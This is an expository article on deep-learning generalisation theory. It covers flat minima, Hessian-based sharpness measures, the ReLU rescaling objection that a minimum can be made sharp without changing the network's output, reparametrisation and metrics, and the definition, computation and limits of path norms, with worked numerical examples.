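# Path norms, rescaling-invariant flatness and generalisation bounds for neural networks

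## What is a flat minimum, and why might it matter for test error?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. In a layered network the input passes through a series of layers, each consisting of simple units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum z. In a ReLU unit, short for rectified linear unit, that function is max{0, z}: a positive sum goes through as it is and a negative one becomes zero. Leaving out the biases, a network of d layers computes

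$$f_w(x) = W_d\,\phi(W_{d-1}\,\phi(\cdots\phi(W_1 x)))$$

where x is the input, $W_i$ is the matrix of weights in layer i, φ applies the ReLU function to every entry, and w stands for all the weights together.

Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to lower the training loss, the average penalty for wrong or unsure answers on m training examples:

$$\hat L(w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(f_w(x_i), y_i)$$

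A minimum is a weight setting from which no small change lowers the training loss. At an interpolating minimum, the training loss is zero. Users care about the error on new examples, which researchers estimate by the test error, the share of mistakes on examples held out of training. The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data.

At a minimum the slope of the loss is zero in every direction, so the effect of a small change ν in the weights depends on the second derivatives. The Hessian H is the matrix that holds them, and

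$$\hat L(w+\nu) \approx \hat L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu^\top H \nu$$

A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. If the loss has a second derivative of 1 with respect to a single weight, moving that weight by 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.005. With a second derivative of 100, the same move raises it by 0.5. When there are many weights, the eigenvalues of the Hessian H give the curvature along its principal directions. Their sum, the trace of H, is a common measure of sharpness.

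This definition does not involve new data. It is a conjecture that flat minima have a smaller generalisation gap, and it attracts attention largely because the number of parameters, the obvious explanation, does not explain generalisation.

### Why counting parameters fails

Classical theory bounds the generalisation gap using the flexibility of the model. The lecture notes *Generalization in Deep Learning* (Mądry, Chepurko and colleagues, 2018) give a bound of roughly √(N/m), where N is the effective number of degrees of freedom and m is the number of training examples. An ordinary image network might have 1.65 million parameters and 50,000 training images. If every parameter counts as a degree of freedom, the formula gives about 5.7, or a gap of at most 570 percentage points. This bound is vacuous because every classifier satisfies it.

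*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) gives strong reason to doubt that a cleverer count would make the approach work. Zhang and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with a random one, then trained the same networks with the same settings as before. A small version of the Inception image network, with 1,649,402 parameters, reached 100 per cent training accuracy on both the real and the random labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75 per cent after training on real labels and 9.78 per cent after training on random labels, which is no better than guessing. The gap between training and test accuracy was therefore about 14 points with real labels and 90 with random ones. Any bound that depends on the architecture alone must be the same in both cases, so it has to be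 at least 90 points, which is too loose to be useful for the network trained on real labels.

The usual methods for preventing overfitting do not resolve this. Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random cropping of the images together raised the test accuracy on real labels only from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. The effect also occurs on large data sets. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20 per cent of the random labels.

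Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct examples of d numbers each. The construction projects the examples onto a line so that they land at n different points, and sets the threshold of one hidden unit just before each point. The k-th point then activates only the first k units, so one can choose the output weights in order, each to fit the label at its own point. For the 50,000 cropped CIFAR-10 images they used (28 × 28 pixels in three colours), this takes 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the Inception network.

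Test error can also fall as width increases the parameter count, the opposite of what we would expect if more parameters meant worse generalisation. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) found that 32 hidden units were enough to fit MNIST's 60,000 handwritten training digits, yet wider networks made fewer errors on the test data.

None of this shows that networks cannot generalise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes only that an informative bound must depend on something besides the architecture, such as margins, weight norms, a prior, the geometry of the data, or the bias of the training algorithm. Flatness is another candidate because it is a property of the particular minimum that training reached.

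### Flat minima and short descriptions

An early argument for flatness comes from data compression. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) applies the minimum description length principle to neural networks. Under this principle, the best model is the one that needs the fewest bits in total to write down its weights and the corrections to its wrong outputs.

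In the mid-1990s Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, connected the cost of the weights to the shape of the loss. They fix a tolerable training error and draw the largest box around the weights, with one edge per weight, inside which the error stays tolerable. Half the edge length for weight i, written $\Delta w_i$, is the precision that this weight needs. Up to a constant, the number of bits for all the weights is

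$$B(w) = \sum_i -\log \Delta w_i$$

so a larger box means a shorter description. In the one-weight example above, with a tolerance of 0.005, the flat minimum allows an error of 0.1 in the weight and the sharp one only 0.01. The sharp minimum costs one more decimal digit, about 3.3 bits. Over a million such weights that is 3.3 million bits.

Their algorithm minimises the training error plus a multiple of B. They compared it with ordinary training in ten pairs of networks on a noisy classification task with 200 training points, where the best possible error rate was 9.27 per cent. Ordinary training gave error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above this optimum, while the flat-minimum search came within 0.25 points of it. The search also beat weight decay and a pruning method at predicting the German stock index. These are clear improvements, but the problems were very small, and the stock-market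 networks had eight or nine hidden units.

The journal version, *Flat Minima* (1997), calls a minimum flat if it lies in a wide, unbroken region of weight settings that all give nearly the same error, a definition that later work adopted. It uses a Bayesian argument to link such regions to low expected overfitting, but this argument does not bound the test error. In the conference version, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber state that inferring few errors from few bits requires two assumptions. Minima of the training error must lie close to the weights one would favour after seeing all possible data, and those weights must not need high precision.

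Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object to this style of explanation. The length of a description depends on the encoding, so the same model can have a short description under one encoding and a long one under another. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model, in this sense, to generalisation, whereas classical theory has such theorems for classes of models. The worry about encodings is concrete for ReLU networks, because rescaling the weights can make a flat minimum sharp without changing the function the network computes.

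In linear models, curvature cannot explain why some optimal solutions generalise far better than others, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the Hessian is the same at all of them.

### The large-batch experiments

Flatness became a central topic again through an engineering problem. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, in which each step follows the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples. Large batches are easier to spread over many processors, but practitioners had noticed that they gave worse test accuracy. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, suspected that large batches lead to sharper minima. To check, they measured the largest rise in training loss within a small box around the weights:

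$$\phi_\epsilon(w) = 100 \times \frac{\max_{|\nu_i| \le \epsilon(|w_i|+1)} \hat L(w+\nu) - \hat L(w)}{1+\hat L(w)}$$

With ε = 0.001, a weight of size 1 may move by at most 0.002. All the weights may move at once, so the measure depends on the direction in which the loss rises most. For a small box, it reflects the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Finding the exact maximum would have taken too much computation, so Keskar and colleagues ran ten iterations of a standard optimiser, which gives a lower bound on it.

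They trained six networks, each from five random starting points, comparing batches of 256 examples with batches of a tenth of the training set (5,000 images for CIFAR-10). They used Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent, and trained until the loss stopped improving. The table gives averages, with sharpness measured at ε = 0.001. TIMIT is a speech data set, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

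| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
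| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Average training accuracy was above 98 per cent for all the networks, so the large-batch networks had not failed to fit the data. (Keskar and colleagues call the drop in test accuracy from small to large batches the "generalization gap", which differs from the gap between test and training error.) The large-batch minimum was sharper in all six cases, by a factor of roughly 9 to 220, but a larger factor did not always mean a larger drop in test accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rose about 170-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while for the shallow CIFAR-100 network, sharpness rose ninefold and accuracy fell by 3.1 points. Comparisons across data sets are crude, but these give no reason to think that the sharpness measure tracks the size of the test error.

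Keskar and colleagues proposed that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of narrow basins, and that large batches have too little noise to do this. To support the idea, they ran a warm-start experiment in which they trained networks with small batches for up to 100 epochs (passes through the data) and switched to large batches at different points. Networks switched early ended in sharp minima with poor accuracy, while those switched late ended in flat minima with good accuracy, perhaps because the small batches had already found a flat basin.

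The case for sharpness as the cause of the accuracy loss is weaker, and the same paper contains some evidence against it. When Keskar and colleagues added shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of the images to the training data, the deep CIFAR-100 network no longer lost accuracy with large batches, reaching 65.9 per cent against 63.1 per cent with small ones. Yet its large-batch minimum was still sharp, with a sharpness of 271.

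Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, then questioned the role of batch size itself. For a fixed number of epochs, a larger batch means fewer weight updates. When they lengthened large-batch training to match the number of updates, and adjusted the learning rate and the normalisation of the layers, the loss in accuracy disappeared. This shows that the original comparison changed more than one thing at a time, but it does not refute the flatness hypothesis. Hoffer and colleagues argued informally that the weights need many updates to travel far enough to find wide minima. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports a similar result. Training on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images lost no accuracy once the learning rate was scaled to the batch size and warmed up gradually.

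More recent replications have had mixed results. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) again found that flatter minima went with higher test accuracy when they varied the batch size, but sharper minima went with higher test accuracy when they varied the amount of training data. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), which uses a different measure of sharpness, reports that flatter minima went with higher accuracy on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, however, a batch size of 128 gave the best accuracy, 80.3 per cent, while a batch size of 32 gave flatter minima but an accuracy of 77.3 per cent.

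### From a correlation to a guarantee

Experiments like these can show that flatness and test error are correlated in some settings, but a guarantee requires a theorem. Most of the relevant theorems use one of two tools.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit noise. To compute it, we label each training input +1 or −1 by coin toss and find the function in the class that agrees best with these labels. The complexity is this best agreement averaged over many rounds of tosses. It is near 0 for a class that cannot fit noise and 1 for a class that can fit any labels. With high probability, the generalisation gap of every function in the class is at most about twice the complexity, plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. The random-label experiment comes close to measuring the complexity directly, and Zhang and colleagues infer a value near 1 for the class of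 all networks with a given architecture, which makes the bound vacuous. The bound becomes informative if we use a smaller class, such as networks whose weights are small in some norm, provided that this class contains the trained network and cannot fit noise.

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a distribution over networks instead of a single network. One chooses a prior distribution over the weights before seeing the data, then adds random noise to the learned weights after training, which gives a new distribution centred on them. The theorem bounds the average test error of the noisy networks by their average training error plus a penalty, which grows with the divergence between the new distribution and the prior and shrinks with the number of examples. As *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, training may adapt the weights to the data, but more adaptation increases the penalty. Flatness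 helps because a flat minimum tolerates a lot of noise before the training error rises, and the resulting wide distribution is usually closer to a broad prior than a narrow one would be, which makes the penalty smaller. The bound also partly answers the objection about encodings, because the prior plays the role of the encoding and the theorem holds for any prior fixed in advance. However, a bad choice of prior can make the penalty so large that the bound is vacuous.

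Neyshabur and colleagues set two requirements for a complexity measure to explain generalisation. A low value must guarantee a small generalisation gap, and networks trained in practice must have low values. The parameter count meets the first requirement but not the second, because real networks have far too many parameters. From the second requirement they derived three tests. The measure should be lower after training on real labels than on random ones, it should fall as extra width improves the test error, and among minima with zero training error it should be lower for those that generalise better.

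Keskar's sharpness did badly on the random-label test. For larger networks it was lower with real labels, as it should be, but for smaller ones it was lower with random labels. It also depends on the scale of the weights, so a low value alone does not guarantee good generalisation. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that sharpness has to be combined with a measure of weight size.

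## Why can a minimum be made sharp without changing the network's output?

Sharpness depends on the scale of the weights, and in a ReLU network that scale is partly arbitrary. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, turned this fact into the standard objection to flatness as an explanation of generalisation. Their argument starts from a property of the ReLU function called positive homogeneity. For any positive number α,

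$$\phi(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\phi(z)$$

Doubling a positive input doubles the output, and a negative input gives zero either way. In a network with one hidden layer, we can therefore multiply the first-layer weights by α and divide the second-layer weights by α, and the two factors cancel:

$$(\alpha^{-1} W_2)\,\phi(\alpha W_1 x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x)$$

If the hidden units have biases, these are also multiplied by α, while the output bias is unchanged. The rescaled network gives the same output on every input, including inputs outside the training set, so its training loss, test error and generalisation gap do not change. In a deeper network, each layer can have its own factor, as long as the factors multiply to 1. One can also rescale a single hidden unit without rescaling the others.

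The smallest example has one hidden unit and two weights, f(x) = v max(0, ux). Suppose there is one training example, x = 1 with y = 1, and the loss is half the squared error. For positive u the loss is

$$\hat L(u,v) = \tfrac{1}{2}(uv-1)^2$$

Every pair of weights with uv = 1 is an interpolating minimum. These pairs form a curve, and rescaling moves the weights along it. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both lie on the curve, and both give the function max(0, x). The Hessian at any point on the curve is

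$$H = \begin{pmatrix} v^2 & 1 \\ 1 & u^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Hessian's trace is u² + v², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Its determinant is u²v² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero, in the direction along the curve, and the other equals the trace.

The trace, u² + v², can grow without limit along the curve, but it cannot fall below 2. Since (|u| − |v|)² cannot be negative, u² + v² is at least 2|uv|, which equals 2 because uv = 1. The trace reaches this minimum when the two weights have the same size, as at (1, 1).

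### What rescaling does to each measure of flatness

The Hessian of a larger network changes in the same way. Stretching a coordinate by α divides the second derivative along it by α², so rescaling divides the second derivatives for the first-layer weights by α² and multiplies those for the second-layer weights by α². If any of these is positive, we can make it as large as we like by choosing α. Dinh and colleagues conclude that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian can be rescaled, without changing the network's output, so that the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, and hence its trace, exceeds any given number.

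Dinh and colleagues show that rescaling a deeper network can make many directions steep. This matters because a few steep directions might do no harm if the rest are flat. They enlarge the layer with the fewest weights and shrink all the others to compensate, which raises the curvature in every shrunken layer. If the Hessian has r non-zero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has n weights, at least r − n eigenvalues can grow without limit. With 5,000 non-zero eigenvalues and 1,000 weights in the smallest layer, at least 4,000 directions can become steep. Biases can reduce this number.

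The volume of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's flat region fails in the opposite way, because it is infinite at every minimum. Around any minimum there is a small box in which the loss stays tolerable. Rescaling maps this box to another tolerable box and multiplies its volume by α raised to the power n₁ − n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. If these numbers differ, the volume can grow without limit. If they are equal, the volume stays the same, but a large enough α gives a box that doesn't overlap the first, and repeating the step gives infinitely many separate boxes in one connected region. In the one-unit example, the loss stays below 0.005 in the strip between the curves uv = 0.9 and uv = 1.1. The strip gets thinner as u grows, but each doubling of u adds the same area, about 0.14.

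The same stretching distorts Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's count of bits. In a ReLU network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, the two layers have 78,400 and 1,000 weights. If we double the first layer's weights and halve the second's, each first-layer weight needs one bit less precision and each second-layer weight needs one bit more. By their formula this saves 77,400 bits, and we can repeat the step to save more. The formula omits the extra digits that larger weights need before the decimal point.

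Keskar's sharpness, the largest rise in loss within a small box around the weights, becomes unreliable when one layer is tiny. Dinh and colleagues shrink the first layer until the box includes a point where all that layer's weights are zero. A network with a zero first layer gives the same output for every input, so the largest loss in the box is at least that of the best constant guess. In the one-unit example with ε = 0.001, Keskar's measure is about 0.0008 at (1, 1) and about 50 at (0.001, 1000). Keskar and colleagues also used a version that searches only a random subspace of the weights. Dinh and colleagues could not construct a similar failure for this version by rescaling ReLU layers.

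Rescaling can make the trace of the Hessian arbitrarily large, but it cannot always make it arbitrarily small. In the one-unit example, the trace never falls below 2. For two layers whose second derivatives sum to T₁ and T₂, rescaling whole layers cannot bring the trace below 2√(T₁T₂). Later accounts sometimes overlook this limit. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, for example, states that rescaling can make the trace arbitrarily large or small.

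The lower limit disappears under weight normalisation, which replaces a weight vector by a length s and a direction v/‖v‖. Multiplying v by 10 then leaves the network's output unchanged without adjusting any other weights, but divides the second derivatives with respect to v by 100. Every minimum therefore has copies that are arbitrarily flat or sharp in v, as Dinh and colleagues point out. Batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's inputs over a batch of examples, allows the same scaling of the weights before it.

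### Rescaling, permutation and changes of coordinates

Rescaling is one of several ways to change a network's weights without changing its function. Another is permutation, which renumbers the hidden units of a layer together with their weights. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings, each at its own point in weight space. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in their survey, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, that rescaling joins equivalent minima into continuous curves and surfaces, while permutation makes separate copies. Permutation does not affect the measures above because it only changes the order in which the weights are listed, so the Hessian has the same eigenvalues at every copy. It can, however, change the measured distance between two trained networks.

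These two kinds of change do not always account for all the weight settings that give the same function. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes several other changes that leave the function the same. If a unit receives a negative sum on every possible input, small changes to its incoming weights have no effect. The weight between two units in consecutive layers can also vary freely if the units are never active together. Grigsby and colleagues proved that if no layer is narrower than the input, a set of weight settings with positive volume has no such extra freedom. Their experiments on randomly initialised networks suggest that these settings become rarer with depth and more common as width and input dimension grow together. Where the extra freedom exists, a measure that is constant under rescaling can still take different values for two weight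 settings with the same function.

Dinh and colleagues also have a more general argument, which applies to any smooth model and has nothing to do with ReLU units. The weights are only one way to label the functions in a family. Suppose w = g(η), where g is a smooth invertible map, and we train η instead of w. The functions are the same, so their test errors are the same, but at a minimum the Hessian becomes

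$$H_\eta = J^\top H J$$

where J is the matrix of first derivatives of g. A suitable g can make a sharp minimum flat or a flat one sharp. Dinh and colleagues even give maps that stretch or squeeze the space inside a ball around one chosen minimum and leave everything outside the ball alone, so that this minimum moves up or down the ranking by flatness.

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, distinguish a change of coordinates from rescaling. Rescaling relates two different points in one weight space, whereas a change of coordinates gives the same point new numbers in a new space with its own loss function. They argue that flatness seems to change under a change of coordinates only because people forget to transform the metric, a positive definite matrix G that assigns a small step ν the squared length νᵀGν. Any measure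 of curvature presupposes a metric, but most authors take G to be the identity and leave it out of their formulas. A change of coordinates transforms G in the same way as H, so G⁻¹H keeps its eigenvalues, trace and determinant.

A worked example takes the loss Σθᵢ² and the new coordinates ψ = 3θ. The second derivative along each axis is 2 in the old coordinates and 2/9 in the new ones, so the minimum appears nine times flatter. But a step of length 1 in θ is a step of length 3 in ψ, so the metric goes from 1 to 1/9, and dividing the new second derivative by the new metric gives 2 again. *On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) similarly argues that Dinh and colleagues compared two parametrisations within one fixed space, when they should have measured each in its own.

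This is a good answer to the argument from coordinates, but it does not solve the rescaling problem, and Kristiadi and colleagues leave invariance under symmetry to future work. With the usual metric, G is the identity at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), and converting it correctly gives the same traces, 2 and 100.01, in every coordinate system. A different metric can fix this. If G has 1/u² and 1/v² on its diagonal, the trace of G⁻¹H is 2u²v², which is 2 everywhere on the curve. But the reply works for any metric, so it gives no reason to prefer this one, and two people using different metrics may rank the same minima differently.

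A popular choice is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change when the weights move. It transforms correctly under rescaling, but a step along the rescaling curve does not change the predictions, so the matrix assigns it length zero and has no inverse. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness* uses the inverse in its definition and assumes that the matrix is positive definite, which does not hold for an ordinary ReLU network. Its experiments avoid the problem by using a diagonal estimate plus a small constant, but the resulting measure is only approximately invariant.

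### How much the objection proves

Low sharpness is not necessary for good generalisation. We can rescale any ReLU network with a low test error and a non-zero Hessian until the Hessian's trace exceeds any proposed threshold, without changing the network's output. A flatter minimum does not necessarily generalise better than a sharper one either, because we can sharpen the better of two minima in the same way until the worse one is flatter. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states the general principle that a quantity is a property of the chosen weights if it can change while the function stays the same. This is no longer much disputed, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, repeats it as the main caution about naive measures of sharpness.

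The lower limit on the trace matters for the separate question of whether every *very* flat minimum generalises. A network with a high test error may have a high lower limit, in which case no rescaling will make it one of the flattest. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, proved this for a class of interpolating minima with high test error, in two-layer networks trained on Gaussian inputs whose labels depend on only a few directions. For ReLU units, even after the best rescaling, the trace of these minima exceeds the smallest trace of any interpolating minimum by a factor of order √n, where n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples that is a factor of about 100, up to constants and logarithmic terms. Rescaling therefore does not by itself refute the claim that the flattest minima generalise, even though it invalidates comparisons between arbitrary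 minima.

The objection also relies on weight settings that training may never reach. Gradient descent with learning rate η stays near a minimum only if η times the largest eigenvalue is at most 2. At (1, 1) this allows any learning rate up to 1, while at (10, 0.1) the limit is about 0.02. Raw sharpness therefore affects where training can settle, even though it is not a property of the function. *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) reports that when rescaled networks were trained further, their flatness soon returned to a more typical value. This may be why raw flatness often correlates with test error despite the objection. If so, the correlation depends on the training method keeping the weights in balance, which makes it a weak basis for a theory.

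Dinh and colleagues accept that the minima found in practice tend to be flatter when they generalise well, but they ask for flatness to be defined more carefully.

### Possible repairs

The simplest repair is to use a quantity that rescaling cannot change. In the one-unit example, the product uv equals 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The path norm combines such products over all the paths through a network, so rescaling does not change it either, but it measures the size of the weights rather than the curvature of the loss. A measure that gives every network the same value is also invariant, so any invariant quantity needs a separate argument to connect it to test error.

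A second option is to minimise the Hessian trace over all rescalings, which gives every point on the curve the value 2. Vardhan and colleagues use this minimum in their proofs for two-layer networks. It is harder to compute in deeper networks, where the factors interact because a weight between two hidden units is multiplied by one unit's factor and divided by the other's.

One can also make the perturbations proportional to the weights. If we raise each weight by 1 per cent instead of by a fixed amount, the loss rises to about 0.0002 from both points. Keskar's box would have this property if each weight could move by ε|w| instead of ε(|w| + 1), though a weight of zero could then not move at all. Multiplying the curvature by the size of the weights has much the same effect. Some rescalings may still change such a measure, however. Zhang, Reid and colleagues point out that several proposals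 use a single factor for each layer, so rescaling one unit at a time changes them. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) has a version for layers and a version for single units, and the latter is unchanged by unit-by-unit rescaling.

The last approach removes the symmetry before measuring flatness. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, treats all weight settings related by a symmetry as one point and takes the Hessian trace on the resulting smaller space. For the one-unit network, that space has a single coordinate, p = uv, the loss is (p − 1)²/2, and the second derivative at the minimum is 1. The result still depends on the choice of metric, which Miyagawa's definition takes as given. If the target were 3 instead of 1, the second derivative at the minimum would still be 1 with respect to p, but 9 with respect to log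 p.

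## What is the path norm?

The path norm extends the product uv from the one-unit network v max(0, ux) to networks of any size. A path starts at an input, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at an output. Multiplying the weights along it gives its path product. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, combined all the path products of a network into one number:

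$$\phi_p(w) = \Big(\sum_{\text{paths}}\ \prod_{e\,\in\,\text{path}} |w_e|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here e runs over the weights on a path, and p is at least 1. The l1 path norm (p = 1) is the sum of the absolute values of the path products, and the l2 path norm (p = 2) is the square root of the sum of their squares. Multiplying the weights makes sense because a large weight into a unit has little effect on the network's output if the weights out of that unit are all small.

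Rescaling a hidden unit by α multiplies one weight by α and divides the next by α on every path through that unit. The two factors cancel, so the path products and the path norm stay the same. Permuting hidden units within a layer does not change the path norm either.

As an example, take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

$$f(x) = 2\max(0,\ x_1 - 2x_2) - \max(0,\ 3x_1)$$

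Suppose a network with two inputs and one output has two hidden units, with incoming weights (1, −2) and (3, 0) and output weights 2 and −1. The products of the weights along its four paths are 2, −4, −3 and 0, so the l1 path norm is 9 and the l2 path norm is √29, or about 5.39.

A more common measure of weight size is the product of one norm per layer. One version uses the largest l1 norm of any unit's incoming weights in each layer. In the example, this is 3 for both the hidden and output layers, so the product is also 9. Doubling the second hidden unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves the function and the path norm unchanged, but the layer norms become 6 and 2.5, and their product rises to 15.

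*A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) points out that the product of layer norms can be huge even when the path norm is zero. Suppose one hidden unit has an incoming weight of 1,000 and an outgoing weight of 0, and another has an incoming weight of 0 and an outgoing weight of 1,000. This network always outputs zero and its path norm is 0, but the product of its layer norms is a million.

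### The path norm and the product of layer norms

For a network with one output, the path norm is never larger than the product of layer norms, and a suitable rescaling makes them equal. This rescaling goes through the hidden layers in order, starting at the input, dividing each unit's incoming weights by their norm and multiplying its outgoing weights by that norm. Once every hidden unit has incoming weights of norm 1, the sum over paths reduces to a sum over the output weights. In the example, the hidden weights become (1/3, −2/3) and (1, 0), the output weights become 6 and −3, and both measures equal 9.

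Neyshabur and colleagues used this argument to prove that, in layered networks, the smallest path norm among all weight settings that compute a given function equals the smallest product of layer norms among them, for any p. A bound on the generalisation gap in terms of one measure therefore also gives a bound in terms of the other. In a trained network, however, the weights need not be at the best rescaling, and the path norm may be much smaller than the product of layer norms.

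The two measures need a small adjustment when a network has several outputs, because the path norm sums over the paths to all the outputs while the layer norm takes only the largest output unit. Gonon and colleagues solve this with a mixed path norm, which they compute separately for each output and then combine.

The path norm is also related to max-norm regularisation, which limits the norm of the incoming weights of every unit. In a network of d layers with one output, the path norm is the smallest max-norm that rescaling can achieve, raised to the power d. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, took this as a reason to prefer the path norm, since max-norm regularisation works well in ReLU networks but depends on how the weights are scaled. In the example, the smallest max-norm is 3 and there are two layers, so the path norm is 3² = 9.

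### Limits of the definition

Two weight settings that give the same function can have different path norms. The network max(0, x) − max(0, x) outputs zero for every input and has an l1 path norm of 2. Setting all its weights to zero leaves the output unchanged but reduces the path norm to 0.

Different functions can also have the same path products. The one-unit network computes max(0, x) when u = v = 1 and min(0, x) when u = v = −1, and uv is 1 in both cases. Gonon and colleagues note that the path products determine the function only when combined with the signs of the weights.

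Despite its name, the path norm is not a norm of the weights. Doubling all the weights in a network of d layers multiplies the path norm by 2ᵈ, whereas a true norm would only double.

The choice of p matters a great deal when networks differ in width. Suppose we replace each hidden unit in the example with 100 identical copies and divide their outgoing weights by 100. The function and the l1 path norm of 9 stay the same, because each path becomes 100 paths, each with a hundredth of the original product. But the l2 path norm falls from 5.39 to 0.54. Neyshabur and colleagues used a similar copying trick to show that with two or more hidden layers of unlimited width, a small path norm with p above 1 gives no guarantee about generalisation.

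### Computation and sensitivity to the inputs

The number of paths grows quickly with depth. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 4,000 units and 10 outputs has about 19 million weights and 125 billion paths. A single forward pass gives the l1 path norm without listing them. We replace every weight by its absolute value, set every input to 1 and add up the outputs. No unit then receives a negative sum, so the ReLU functions change nothing and the total includes the absolute product of every path. In the example with two hidden units, both units output 3, and the result is 2 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 9. For the l2 path norm, we use squared weights and take the square root at the end. The hidden units then output 5 and 9, and the result is √(4 × 5 + 1 × 9) = √29.

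The l1 path norm also limits how quickly the output can change with the input. For a given input, the output is a sum over the paths on which every hidden unit is active, meaning that it receives a positive sum:

$$f(x) = \sum_{\text{active paths}} (\text{path product}) \times (\text{input at the start of the path})$$

As long as the same units stay active, a change of at most ε in every input changes the output by at most ε times the sum of the absolute products of the active paths. That sum cannot exceed the l1 path norm. A straight line between two inputs crosses only finitely many regions with different active units, so we can add up the changes along it and obtain a bound for any two inputs:

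$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \phi_1(w)\,\max_i |x_i - x_i'|$$

A function that satisfies such an inequality with some finite constant is called Lipschitz. The bound can be loose because the path norm includes inactive paths and sums absolute values, so positive and negative products cannot cancel. In the example, the function is steepest where only the first hidden unit is active. The slopes there are 2 and −4, so the smallest valid constant is 6, while the path norm gives 9.

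This inequality concerns changes to the inputs, not to the weights, so it is not a statement about sharpness.

### Modern architectures

The original definition covers networks without biases or pooling. Gonon and colleagues extended it to most modern image networks by means of the path-lifting Φ, the map from the weights w to the vector that holds every path product. The path norm is the norm of this vector. They describe the network as a graph without loops, in which paths may have different lengths, and fit the usual components into it as follows:

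- A skip connection, which carries the output of one layer past the next ones, adds shorter paths.
- A bias starts a path of its own, as if it were a weight from an extra input that always equals 1.
- A convolution is an ordinary layer in which many weights are equal or zero.
- Average pooling over n values is a unit with n weights of 1/n and no ReLU function.
- Batch normalisation, once training is over, is a fixed multiplication and shift.

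The simple forward pass can underestimate the path norm of a network with max-pooling units, which output the largest of several values. For a given input, only the path through the largest value is active, but the path norm includes every path because a different input may activate a different one. If two paths with product 1 meet in a max-pooling unit, the pass gives max(1, 1) = 1, while the l1 path norm is 2. With pooling over nine values, as in the ResNet image networks, a single pooling unit could make the result up to nine times too small. Gonon and colleagues proved that the pass gives the correct path norm if we replace each max-pooling unit with a sum. They computed the path norms of trained ResNets this way and found them to be enormous for p = 1.

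Attention, the central component of transformers, does not fit into this framework. An attention layer outputs a weighted average of its inputs and computes the weights from those inputs, so the product along a path through the layer changes with the inputs. No finite number could replace the path norm in the inequality above either, because the usual dot-product attention is not Lipschitz over all inputs. Kim and colleagues proved this, and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reviews the result.

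For example, suppose attention averages three inputs, 0, R and −R, weighting each by the exponential of its product with the first input. The first output is 0. If we raise the first input slightly above 0, the average shifts towards R, and the output rises by about (1 + 2R²)/3 times the change in the input. This factor is about 6,667 for R = 100 and grows without limit as R increases.

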